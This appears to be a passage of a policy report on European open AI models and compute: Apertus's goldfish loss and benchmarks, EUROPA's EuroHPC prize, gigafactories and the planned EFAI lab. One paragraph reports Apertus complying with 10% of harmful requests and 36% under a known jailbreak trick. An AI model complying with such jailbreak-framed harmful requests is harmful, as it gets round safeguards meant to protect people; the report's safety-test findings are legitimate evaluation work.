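A model that sees a passage often enough may learn it by heart, which creates copyright and privacy problems. To prevent this, the team used a method called goldfish loss. In ordinary training, the model predicts every token and learns from every error. Goldfish loss ignores the errors on about one token in 50:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ Gᵢ × log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

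Gᵢ is 0 for an ignored token and 1 for the others, and n is the number of tokens with Gᵢ = 1. The model isn't trained to predict the ignored tokens, so it would have to guess them to reproduce the passage. A passage of 500 tokens has about ten ignored tokens. If the model guessed each correctly half the time, it would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

The software picks which tokens to ignore by a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before each one, so it ignores the same tokens in every identical copy of a passage. If it chose them at random, the model would eventually learn every token of a passage that appeared on many websites.

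To test the method, the team put passages from old books into the training data between one and 128 times. It then gave the finished models the beginning of each passage and scored how much of the next 500 tokens they generated matched the original in order. The average score was about 0.18 whether a passage had appeared in the training data 128 times or not at all.

The method failed on some famous texts. Of 10,672 passages, 22 scored at least 0.7, and all came from works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which exist online in many slightly different versions. A different line break changes the 50 preceding tokens, which determine where the gaps fall, so the model can learn from one version the tokens left out of another. Popular novels and news agency reports also circulate in several versions, so the protection is probably weakest for some of the texts whose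 owners are most likely to sue.

The team also trained smaller models, up to 8 billion parameters, with and without goldfish loss. The method reduced recitation without a consistent loss of ability. The team did not make this comparison at 70 billion parameters, which would have needed a second training run of six million GPU-hours.

### How good it was in 2025

At its release Apertus was one of the strongest fully open models in languages other than English, but it was well behind the best open-weight models of its size. The technical report compares it with OLMo 2, a fully open model from the American non-profit Ai2, and with open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba:

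| Test (score in %) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Programming, best of ten attempts (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

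Meta's model scored higher than Apertus even on a test of knowledge about Switzerland that the Apertus team had written. Apertus was better at translating between German and all six written varieties of Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. In *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, slides for a talk in May, Schlag (2026) calls the first version of Apertus comparable to and competitive with Meta's Llama 3 family. That description is fair for some multilingual tests but overstates Apertus's performance in mathematics and programming.

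Two training choices help to explain the results. Most competitors had been trained with reinforcement learning, which is known to improve mathematics and programming, but Apertus had not. The larger model gained surprisingly little from its size. Before the final stages of training, it scored 65.2% on the general knowledge test, against 61.6% for a model with about a ninth as many parameters. The team suspects that it used too low a learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. It did not have time to try other values at that scale.

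The team ran its own safety tests on the models. The larger model complied with 10% of direct harmful requests in a standard test, and with 36% when the requests used a known trick for getting round safeguards. The team did not try to make the model resist such tricks, reasoning that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards anyway, and left that protection to whoever runs the model. Manual checks, which covered biological and chemical weapons and medical misinformation, found nothing that the team thought should delay the release.

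### Apertus 1.5 and its users

The universities released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. They continued training the two existing models instead of starting again, and added reasoning and the ability to process images and audio. The models can now take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The universities had not yet published benchmark results when they put the weights online.

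Outside users see an improvement but still prefer other models for harder work. Artificialy, a company in Ticino, told Ibrahim that Apertus is not yet as good as other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tried version 1.5 in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. The model followed instructions better than the previous version and more readily reported that it lacked information, but too many of its statements went beyond its sources. Liip has not used it for clients. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* warns against comparing it directly with the small OpenAI model that the service normally uses.

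The Swiss AI Initiative still describes Apertus as competitive with top open models of the same size. Even if that were true, the best open-weight models are now much larger. The closest comparison is K2 Horizon, which is also fully open. Its flagship used about a third as much training compute as the larger Apertus model. Chips therefore explain only part of Apertus's distance from the leaders, and the model's design and the work after the main training run probably matter at least as much.

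Users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, up from 1.8 million at the end of 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one user may download a model many times and never run it for anything important. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 outside deployments of Apertus and more than 100 models that other developers have made from it.

Apertus's most convincing use is translation. The canton of Ticino has adopted it for administrative documents, including those of its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages and does not want to send them to a commercial provider. In October, *Lia Rumantscha* (2026) reported that the model's Romansh had improved markedly, with help from the translation system of the language's umbrella organisation.

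Apertus's openness attracted other users. AI Singapore, which has also built on Alibaba's Qwen, made a version of its SEA-LION model from Apertus because its researchers needed to know exactly what was in the training data. EPFL used Apertus as one of the bases for a set of medical models. Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use Apertus to search years of debates in the cantonal parliament and compare what politicians said with what they later did, according to CSCS (2026).

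### What an academic lab finds hard

Engineers built Alps for many kinds of science, and months of continuous training on thousands of chips was a new use for it. Slow storage made the early runs uneven until the team moved its data to faster drives. The operating system sometimes took up chip memory that the training software needed. CSCS had to reserve part of the machine, with spare chips in case some failed, and raise the time limit for a job to 48 hours. Each job queued the next one before it ended. The software saved a copy of the model every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed, because something usually failed within hours.

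The team solved these problems, which shows that a shared supercomputer can train a model of this size. Continuing the work after the run is harder, because other scientists are waiting to use Alps. A company can use its chips for reinforcement learning and new experiments as soon as a run ends. Version 1.5 came almost 11 months after the first. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that the first version was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

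Many of the people who train models at a university are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who usually leave after a few years. They need publications to get their next job, and fixing a storage system rarely leads to a paper. The technical report partly makes up for this turnover by recording what went wrong and how the engineers fixed it, but a new team would still have to learn much of the work by doing it.

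The universities have little capacity to run Apertus for the public. In July 2026, CSCS started an online service for the model, open only to its own users and Swiss academics. Others can run the model themselves, rent it from companies such as Swisscom, or use a chat service from the non-profit Public AI (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). Leaving public access to others saves the universities money and staff, but they see few of the conversations that companies use to find and correct a model's mistakes.

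Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that under an agreement with Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email, the Apertus researchers will receive feedback that users of Proton's AI assistant choose to share. Because sharing is voluntary, the feedback may not represent ordinary users very well.

In May 2026 Schlag planned to release Apertus 2.0 that year, at up to ten times the size of the first version, but by September the official roadmap listed it for 2027. If the new model used all 700 billion parameters for every token and trained on as much text as before, it would need about 60 million GPU-hours, or nearly two-thirds of Alps's capacity for a year. Other scientists would be unlikely to accept that. But Schlag also promises that it will cost no more to run than the first version, which suggests a mixture-of-experts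 design. If it activated about 70 billion parameters per token, its main training run would take roughly as much compute as the first version's.

### The answer to the critics

Within weeks of the first release, some users called Apertus "unusable" and complained that it got basic questions wrong. The team replies that these users are judging it by the wrong standard. Schlag says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", and Lavrovsky says it was never meant to rival ChatGPT. They see it as a foundation that others can inspect and adapt.

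This works well for Ticino's translators and for researchers who need to know what a model was trained on. It is a less convincing argument for sovereign AI, a term the team itself uses, because a Swiss company that only wants to keep its data at home can run a better open-weight model on its own machines. Since September 2026 it can also choose K2 Horizon, which is fully open and stronger in English. Apertus's remaining advantages are its wide range of languages and its treatment of opt-outs, which matter a great deal to some public bodies but very little to most businesses.

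Schlag gives another reason for building the model, quoting the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Switzerland now has dozens of people who have helped to train a large model from scratch, and it would need them if foreign developers stopped publishing their weights. Building the model was a cheap way to gain this experience, since it cost less than buying and running 500 of the chips in Mistral's new data centre. Keeping the experience will take permanent jobs for at least some of the team, which a one-off grant of CHF 20 million cannot fund.

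## EUROPA and EuroHPC: a consortium chosen to train on shared European machines

In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, to build an open model that works in all 24 official EU languages and has more than 400 billion parameters. EUROPA has to train the model on computers that the EU shares with more than 30 countries, whereas the Apertus team used a computer owned by one of its own universities. EUROPA expects to release the model in 2027.

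### How EuroHPC buys supercomputers

EuroHPC, the joint buyer of supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, has bought 12 machines so far, including JUPITER in Germany, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

A country or group of countries offers a site. EuroHPC runs the tender and usually pays up to half the cost, and the hosts pay the rest. EuroHPC owns the largest machines, and local computing centres run them. Each side gets computing time roughly in proportion to its contribution. Applicants from any participating country can compete for EuroHPC's share, and the hosts distribute their own.

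LUMI-AI, the newest order, follows this pattern. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EuroHPC is paying half of the €387.8 million cost, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland are paying the other half. Bull, which the French state bought in March 2026, will build the machine in Kajaani in northern Finland, using its own network and cooling technology but American chips from AMD. The machine should start operating in the second half of 2027, with about ten times the AI capacity of LUMI, the supercomputer already in Kajaani.

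LUMI-AI costs a little over half as much as the 13,800 chips that Mistral is buying with its bank loan. It has to serve scientists and companies in six countries, plus everyone who applies through EuroHPC.

### How to apply for time

A university usually applies through one of EuroHPC's access calls. It describes the research, says which machine it wants and for how many hours, and shows that its software runs well on it. Experts rank the proposals, and the winners get a fixed number of hours, which they normally must use within a year. The EuroLLM project, for example, used a grant from the largest category to train a 9-billion-parameter model on 400 Nvidia H100 chips in the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona.

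A startup is more likely to go through an AI Factory, a support centre attached to a supercomputer. Its engineers help companies prepare data, adapt their software and train models. EuroHPC has 19 of these factories and 13 "antennas", which offer similar help elsewhere and connect users to a factory's supercomputer. Small companies pay nothing for the support.

Under rules from 2025, a company new to supercomputers can request up to 5,000 GPU-hours and a more experienced one up to 50,000, and they get an answer within days. Larger requests get a fuller review. 50,000 hours is enough to adapt an existing model, but the main training run of the larger Apertus model took 120 times as many.

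EuroHPC also grants "strategic access" to a few projects that the EU considers especially important. EUROPA won its time this way, through a contest.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The European Commission and EuroHPC opened the contest on 13 February 2026 and gave applicants two months to apply. The Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) promised one winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year. The winner's model should "outperform state-of-the-art systems" on a range of tasks.

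The entry rules left few candidates. CINECA, the Italian centre that runs the supercomputer Leonardo, summarised them in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). Universities could join a consortium, but a private company had to lead it, and the industrial members had to be established in the EU and under EU control. Applicants also needed experience of building models with more than 100 billion parameters and expertise in all the official EU languages. Apart from Domyn, Mistral is the obvious European company with models that large.

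The prize is computing time and help from the AI Factories. CINECA mentions no cash, so the members presumably have to pay their own engineers and prepare their own data.

The European Commission announced the winner on 19 June, although the organisers had planned to do so in May. Its announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), names only Domyn. In the press, *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT* (Petryszyn, 2026) identifies Domyn's partner as the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organisation for applied research, and *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026) specifies two Fraunhofer institutes, IAIS and IIS. Both institutes had worked on Teuken-7B, a small 2024 model that covers all 24 official EU languages, so they bring the language experience that the rules required.

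The Commission calls the planned model open source. The contest rules, as CINECA gives them, require open weights and an open architecture. EUROPA could meet those requirements without publishing its training data, which would make the model open-weight rather than fully open, as Apertus is. The Commission's announcement also does not name a licence, which matters to businesses because even a licence that allows commercial use can carry restrictions, as Mistral's licence for Large 4 does.

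### Domyn

Uljan Sharka founded the company in 2016 as iGenius and renamed it in 2025. It sells models to banks, insurers, defence contractors and governments that want to control the software themselves. Customers get access to the code and can train the models further on their own data.

Domyn had the large models the contest required. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists Domyn Large, with 263 billion parameters, and Colosseum 355B. But Nvidia has described its work with Domyn on Colosseum 355B as continued pretraining, meaning further training of an existing model, so it is weaker evidence that Domyn can train a model of this size from scratch. Domyn has compared the larger model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, but nobody outside the company has reproduced the comparison.

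The company is also building its own supercomputer, again called Colosseum, in southern Italy. *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it will have 80 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each, or 5,760 chips. The advertised speed of 115 exaflops (115 × 10^18 operations per second) works out at 20 × 10^15 per chip, which is Nvidia's figure for its least precise arithmetic. At the precision that most developers use for training, each chip reaches about 2.5 × 10^15, so Colosseum would reach about 14 exaflops. That is still about 50% more than the cluster on which Mistral trained Large 4.

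In August 2026, Domyn raised about $1.1 billion to expand Colosseum, with roughly 90% of the money coming as debt. Trade reports put its recurring revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. At an assumed rate of 8%, interest on the debt would be about $80 million a year, which could easily exceed that revenue. Domyn will therefore need to sell much of Colosseum's time, even if its researchers would like to use it for EUROPA.

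Domyn (2026) says it is building the supercomputer with Nvidia and the UAE. Domyn therefore relies on foreign chips and partners for its own machine, although it leads a consortium meant to make Europe less dependent. The contest required EU control of the company, which a foreign partner in a data centre does not change.

### What 2.5% amounts to

The Commission expressed the prize as a percentage, so its size in chips has to be estimated. EuroHPC's working machines together are about as fast as 38,000 Nvidia H100s. JUPITER alone accounts for about 24,000 of these. The prize would then equal 950 chips running all year:

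950 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.3 million GPU-hours

At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for an H100, that comes to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. New machines would raise the figure, but it would fall by about half if "EuroHPC capacity" means only the hours that EuroHPC controls, excluding the host countries' hours. It could also be lower because the Commission promised "up to" 2.5%.

The prize is larger than the six million GPU-hours used for Apertus's main training run but smaller than the estimate for Mistral Large 4. It also has to cover experiments and failed attempts. At $2 per GPU-hour, it is worth about $17 million, a tenth of what Canada awarded Cohere for computing.

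The leading labs' clusters have 100,000 chips or more, about a hundred times the scale of this access. Portugal's science foundation, FCT, is therefore wrong to say in *European Commission launches Frontier AI Grand Challenge* that the access guarantees conditions comparable to those behind the world's most advanced models. Domyn's own Colosseum, once fully working, could do the amount of computing that the access provides in less than four weeks.

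The title of European champion may therefore be worth more to Domyn than the computing hours. Domyn can show banks and ministries that the Commission picked it, and it raised its $1.1 billion two months after winning.

### 400 billion parameters and the 10^25 threshold

The size requirement implies very different amounts of computing, depending on the design. If a model uses all 400 billion parameters for every token, each token costs 6 × 400 × 10^9, or 2.4 × 10^12, operations. The number of tokens at which it crosses the EU's threshold is:

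10^25 ÷ (2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 4.2 trillion tokens

That is a small amount of text by current standards. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens and K2 Horizon's flagship on 17 trillion. A 400-billion-parameter model of this kind would cross the threshold after training on less than a third as many tokens as Apertus did, and would then presumably face the extra legal duties for systemic-risk models.

In a mixture of experts only the active parameters count, so the model can train on far more text before it reaches the threshold:

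| Design | Parameters active per token | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, all active | 400 billion | 4.2 trillion |
| 400 billion, a tenth active | 40 billion | 42 trillion |
| 500 billion, 6% active | 30 billion | 56 trillion |

The last row is probably closest to EUROPA. 葉 reports that EUROPA plans a model with about 500 billion parameters, and 6% of parameters are active in K2 Horizon's flagship. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, under a quarter of the estimated prize. If all 500 billion parameters were active, it would take 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the prize. EUROPA therefore has enough compute for a mixture of experts, which the Commission suggested in the call, but not for a conventional model of the required size.

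In this design, the router keeps sending tokens to experts on different chips, so the chips spend more time waiting for the network, and real utilisation will probably be below 40%.

The call's requirement of "a computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters" also looks odd given these numbers, because parameters measure a model's size, not its computation. A developer can reach 400 billion with little extra training compute by adding experts, only a few of which process each token. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters but scores less than half as much as the leaders on the Intelligence Index, although the Commission associates the 400 billion scale with the world's most advanced systems. A minimum score on independent tests would have been a better measure of what Europe was buying.

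The EU's own "frontier" model will also probably stay well below the compute level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk, because most models EUROPA could realistically train with its prize would fall well short of it.

### Progress since June

Domyn released a smaller model, Domyn Edge, on 20 October. It has 4 billion parameters, and Domyn trained it on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo. This gave the company useful practice in preparing a data set of about the right size and training a model on a EuroHPC machine. But training Edge took only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a ninth of what the 500-billion-parameter model in the table would need for 15 trillion tokens.

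So far, the only evidence about the main model comes from plans. The year of computing time is consistent with a 2027 release if training started in the second half of 2026. If the release slips into 2028, the computing time will probably have run out, and EUROPA would have to finish the model on Colosseum or apply for more time.

### Earlier consortia and the cost of having many partners

The EU had already tried smaller contests and larger consortia. Its Large AI Grand Challenge offered up to four companies €250,000 and two million GPU-hours each, according to the European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *AI-BOOST Large AI Grand Challenge*. Winners had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. They could then either release it for non-commercial use or just publish their findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.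 The Commission set stricter terms for EUROPA, which has to release its weights.

One winner was Tilde, a language-technology company in Latvia. In September 2025, about 15 months after the award, it released TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model it had trained on LUMI, under a licence that allows commercial use.

OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 partners, including universities, companies and computing centres. ELLIS Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* puts the project's budget at €37.4 million. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and the Finnish company AMD Silo AI co-leads it. Fraunhofer IAIS belongs to both OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA.

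OpenEuroLLM released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 2 December 2026, 22 months after the consortium started. In *First year progress and next steps* (March 2026), it had planned a model of about this size "by next summer". If that meant summer 2026, the model was several months late.

OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* says the team trained the model on about ten trillion tokens, using 1,024 of Leonardo's chips. According to OpenEuroLLM's model page, about 80% of the training text was English, code and mathematics, and the other 20% covered the project's target languages. About 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English. Prelude comes with its code, logs and intermediate versions, but GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the data for the last phase of training is still to come. A version that follows instructions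 is also pending, so ordinary users can't do much with Prelude yet.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | A consortium of universities and companies | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Domyn Edge | One company | 4 billion | 13 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Prelude 9B | 20 partners | 9 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
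| Apertus 70B | Two universities and their computing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The Swiss initiative took 21 months from its start to its first release, about as long as OpenEuroLLM, but its larger model used 12 times as much compute as Prelude. The number of partners in OpenEuroLLM may explain the difference. Its budget of €37.4 million is less than €2 million per partner, and some of that is spent on meetings and reports. Hajič has called building such a model "within a large consortium" a challenging task.

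But OpenEuroLLM also had to wait for computers. In December 2025, ten months after the project started, it announced that EuroHPC had granted it strategic access to more than ten million GPU-hours on LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). By contrast, the Swiss team could plan around one machine from the beginning, and Tilde, working alone, won its computing time before it started on its model.

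Using four machines also created extra work. LUMI has AMD chips and the other three have mostly Nvidia ones, so the partners had to build software that runs on both. They also had to copy data sets to several centres. They describe this approach as a way to avoid depending on one cluster. It is sensible for a project that controls none of the machines, but a company with its own data centre would not have needed it.

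OpenEuroLLM also trained small reference models in many languages so that researchers could compare data sets, helped build a large collection of text under permissive licences, and set up a shared catalogue of training data. A company might have skipped this work, much of which EUROPA can use.

There is some evidence that having many partners slows a project down, but the late grant of computing time explains OpenEuroLLM's delay at least as well. EUROPA has far fewer known members and received its computing time with the award, so if it also runs late, the delay will be hard to blame on the number of partners.

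### Whether shared machines suit a frontier lab

Critics of public supercomputers say the rules for using them suit science better than frontier AI. A climate scientist needs a certain number of hours for one simulation and then spends months on the results, whereas an AI lab trains almost continuously.

Queues are the easiest part of this problem to solve. CSCS avoided them by reserving part of Alps for Apertus, and OpenEuroLLM used 1,024 of Leonardo's chips for a run of many weeks. If JUPITER's operators similarly set aside 8,000 chips, about a third of the machine, EUROPA could use its whole year's allotment in 43 days.

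Fixed allotments of computing time are a more serious problem. Mistral spent three extra weeks on reinforcement learning after the preview of Large 4 and improved the model a great deal. A lab with a fixed number of hours can extend training like this only if it has saved some, and it can't know in advance how many it will need. Hajič said in March that securing more compute for the final models remained a significant challenge, three months after his project had received its ten million hours. On Leonardo's older chips, training a model with 32 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens would take roughly four million hours. A model the size of the larger Apertus would take more than nine million and leave almost nothing for experiments. OpenEuroLLM's website now describes a 32-billion-parameter run.

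Slow public purchasing also puts a lab at a disadvantage. LUMI opened in 2022, and LUMI-AI will follow about five years later. A public buyer has to agree on a site, secure money from several governments and run a tender, whereas SpaceXAI or Mistral can order chips as soon as it has the funding. OpenEuroLLM was still training on Leonardo in 2026, using a generation of chips that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

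In Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026), Sharka argues that Europe already has enough computing power to produce a frontier model, but would need far more to run it for hundreds of millions of people. He wants to spread that capacity across all 27 EU countries. He is right that shared research machines are unsuitable for serving models, but Domyn builds and sells the capacity he is calling for, so he has an interest in the argument.

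His claim about producing a model is much weaker. If EuroHPC gave one lab all its machines for 90 days, the lab could reach about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is less than half of what a cluster of 100,000 H100s delivers, and the allocation would stop all other work on the machines.

The objection is therefore right about the symptoms, but better access rules would not be enough. Even if EuroHPC removed every queue, EUROPA would still have the equivalent of 950 chips. Giving one lab a larger share would leave less for weather models, drug research and other users, and the countries that paid for the machines would have to agree. A jointly owned European lab, which several researchers and officials have proposed, would face the same problem if it relied on EuroHPC.

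### The gigafactories

The EU has responded with plans for much larger sites used only for AI. EuroHPC's mandate has covered these "AI gigafactories" since early 2026, and the Commission opened the bidding on 30 July. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the Commission wants up to seven, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. One site would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU.

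The programme should cost about €30 billion, or €4.3 billion per site. The per-site figure is at the upper end of Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a cluster of this size, so the budget is realistic if bidders spend it mostly on one generation of chips. Private investors are supposed to provide €20 billion, and the EU and its member states the other €10 billion.

Only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened, according to Stan. That would pay for less than a quarter of one gigafactory. Part of the rest will probably have to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reports that the Commission wants the sites to be working by mid-2028. That looks optimistic for most of them, since LUMI-AI, a much smaller machine with its funding agreed, will take a year or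 more from order to operation.

Access to the chips will also depend on who owns them. Private investors will want to rent them to paying customers. If the public funders receive computing time in proportion to their contribution, as they do at EuroHPC's existing machines, they would control about a third of the capacity. With seven sites, that would be more than 230,000 chips, at least six times what EuroHPC has now. Researchers, startups and public bodies could expect to share that time, which would be enough for a serious training run without shutting out other users.

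Europe would still have to buy the chips from American companies, and an export ban before 2028 would stop the programme. The gigafactories also come too late for EUROPA's first model. A successor could train on one, but Domyn would have to rent computing time at market prices or win another public contest.

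## A lab owned by several countries: the European Future AI Initiative and larger proposals

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. EFAI is meant to be a laboratory with several years of funding and its own research programme, unlike EUROPA, which won a year of computing time to deliver one model. It is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, so all its figures are plans.

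Researchers and politicians have argued since at least 2017 for a jointly owned AI lab, usually called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some of their proposals would cost more than thirty times as much as EFAI.

### What the seven countries launched

The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a lab that combines public computing capacity with private investment. It will be a non-profit, and private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the total initial funding at over €1 billion.

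The evidence for the amount of computing is weaker. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts it at 100 million GPU-hours a year, but AI software wrote that article from a report by FrenchWeb, and nobody read it before publication.

The public contribution is also hard to value. Subtracting €800 million from the total of "over €1 billion" leaves a little over €200 million for it. At $2 per GPU-hour, five years of computing at the reported rate would be worth $1 billion, or about €860 million. Either the computing time comes on top of the €1 billion, or the governments have valued it at roughly €0.40 per GPU-hour, which might cover electricity and maintenance but not the chips.

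Paperjam's *IA* reports that the countries have not yet settled what each will contribute. This matters more for EFAI than it would for a company with cash. If Germany provides less time on JUPITER than the others expect, Luxembourg cannot make up the difference.

EFAI is a non-profit with no shareholders, so "owned by several countries" describes it only loosely. Whoever appoints its board and divides up its computing time will control it. Its advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Advisers can influence what a lab studies, but they don't normally control its budget.

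Private partners will get no shares in return for their €800 million. They may hope to learn results early, recruit the staff, or build good relations with seven governments. A partner that wants to learn results early has a reason to slow publication, which would conflict with the promise of an open lab.

EFAI's research will cover new kinds of AI architecture, including models of the physical world, according to Le Fil IA. This is close to the work of AMI Labs and several of the SPRIND teams. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* mentions a public-private collaboration among the same seven countries, launched at the same summit to foster new European startups. This is probably EFAI, in which case its rules on intellectual property will matter as much as its rules on publication. A researcher who publishes a method can still found a company on the unpublished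 know-how, and the lab could ask for a share of that company or let the founders keep all of it.

The summit also produced pledges that could help EFAI or compete with it. Mistral and ASML said they would develop European computing capacity, and 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total. The European Commission is preparing a fund to buy shares in technology companies, and a startup that came out of EFAI might raise money from it. However, Mistral will be trying to hire the same researchers.

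### A year of delay

France, Germany and the Commission announced the project as the European Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025, around the time of a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, described it as the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative and expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2026, but it launched eight months after that quarter ended.

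By then the group had grown from two countries to seven. The new members brought useful supercomputers: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and a smaller EuroHPC machine in Luxembourg. But each new member also has a ministry with its own budget rules and universities to protect. Spain, which hosts MareNostrum 5, is not among the seven.

"Future" had also replaced "Frontier" in the name. The change could be branding or an admission that the lab would not try to match the leading models. The research on new architectures fits the second explanation, although Telecompaper still calls EFAI a frontier lab.

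CFG had said the organisers needed a clear mission, a way to share resources, suitable security, leaders who understand both technology and politics, and governance that can adapt quickly. Some of these aims are in tension. CFG wanted the lab to make models more reliable, which favours patient work on known systems, whereas a search for new architectures favours trying many risky ideas. Security and openness conflict more directly. A lab that publishes its models has little reason to guard them afterwards, but it must keep them secure until it decides that publication is acceptable.

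Shared research computers are poor places to keep secrets because hundreds of outside users log in remotely. In May 2020, intruders used stolen login details to get into several European supercomputers, and centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland took machines offline in response. If EFAI's models pass between computers in several countries, the weights are only as safe as the least secure computer.

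The delay also reduces how much of a leading training run EFAI's budget can cover. If EFAI starts in spring 2027, about a year and a half will have passed since the announcement. At the rate of increase that Epoch AI found, the hardware and energy for such a run will by then cost six or seven times as much as when the project began.

### What 100 million GPU-hours could train

If chips run all year, each provides 8,760 GPU-hours:

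100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for an H100, they would deliver:

100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP a year

This is about 12 times the estimated value of EUROPA's prize.

| Possible use | Training compute | Share of EFAI's year |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating K2 Horizon's flagship | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 2% |
| Repeating the larger Apertus model | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
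| Repeating Mistral Large 4 | about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 14% |
| Matching 100,000 H100s for 90 days | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 210% |
| Matching Colossus 2 for 90 days | about 10^27 FLOP | 700% |

EFAI could therefore train a model of Mistral Large 4's size and have most of that year's computing allocation left for other work. It would need its whole allocation for seven years to match what SpaceXAI's largest data centre can do in three months.

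These figures depend heavily on the type of chip. One of Leonardo's older chips does about a third as much work per hour as an H100, while the newest Nvidia chips do two and a half times as much as an H100. EFAI has not named the machines, so the 100 million hours could mean anything from 4.5 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, an eightfold range.

A research lab would also be unwise to spend most of its computing on one model. Testing a new architecture usually means training a series of small models and checking whether the advantage over a standard design grows or shrinks with size. A common rule, from research at DeepMind in 2022, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. With N parameters, the compute for one test is then:

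6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Testing an idea on a model with one billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A test with ten billion parameters takes 1.2 × 10^22, and one with 100 billion takes 1.2 × 10^24. EFAI's yearly allocation would be enough for about 12,000 tests at ten billion parameters or 120 at 100 billion. EFAI would have as much computing as nearly 60 SPRIND teams combined, if each team spent all its first-stage money on chips. It could test whether a promising idea still works with tens of billions of parameters, which those teams can't afford to do.

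### Pooling hours and pooling chips

EFAI can use its allocation for a large training run only if enough of it is in one place. Suppose the biggest block any member can reserve is 5,000 chips for 90 days. At the speed assumed above, the run would reach about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than the estimate for Mistral Large 4, no matter how many hours the other countries contributed.

The difficulty is the connection between sites. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different pieces of text and, every few seconds, combine the adjustments they have calculated. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, the adjustments come to 200 gigabytes, which take 16 seconds to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If the calculation takes ten seconds, the chips spend more than half their time waiting.

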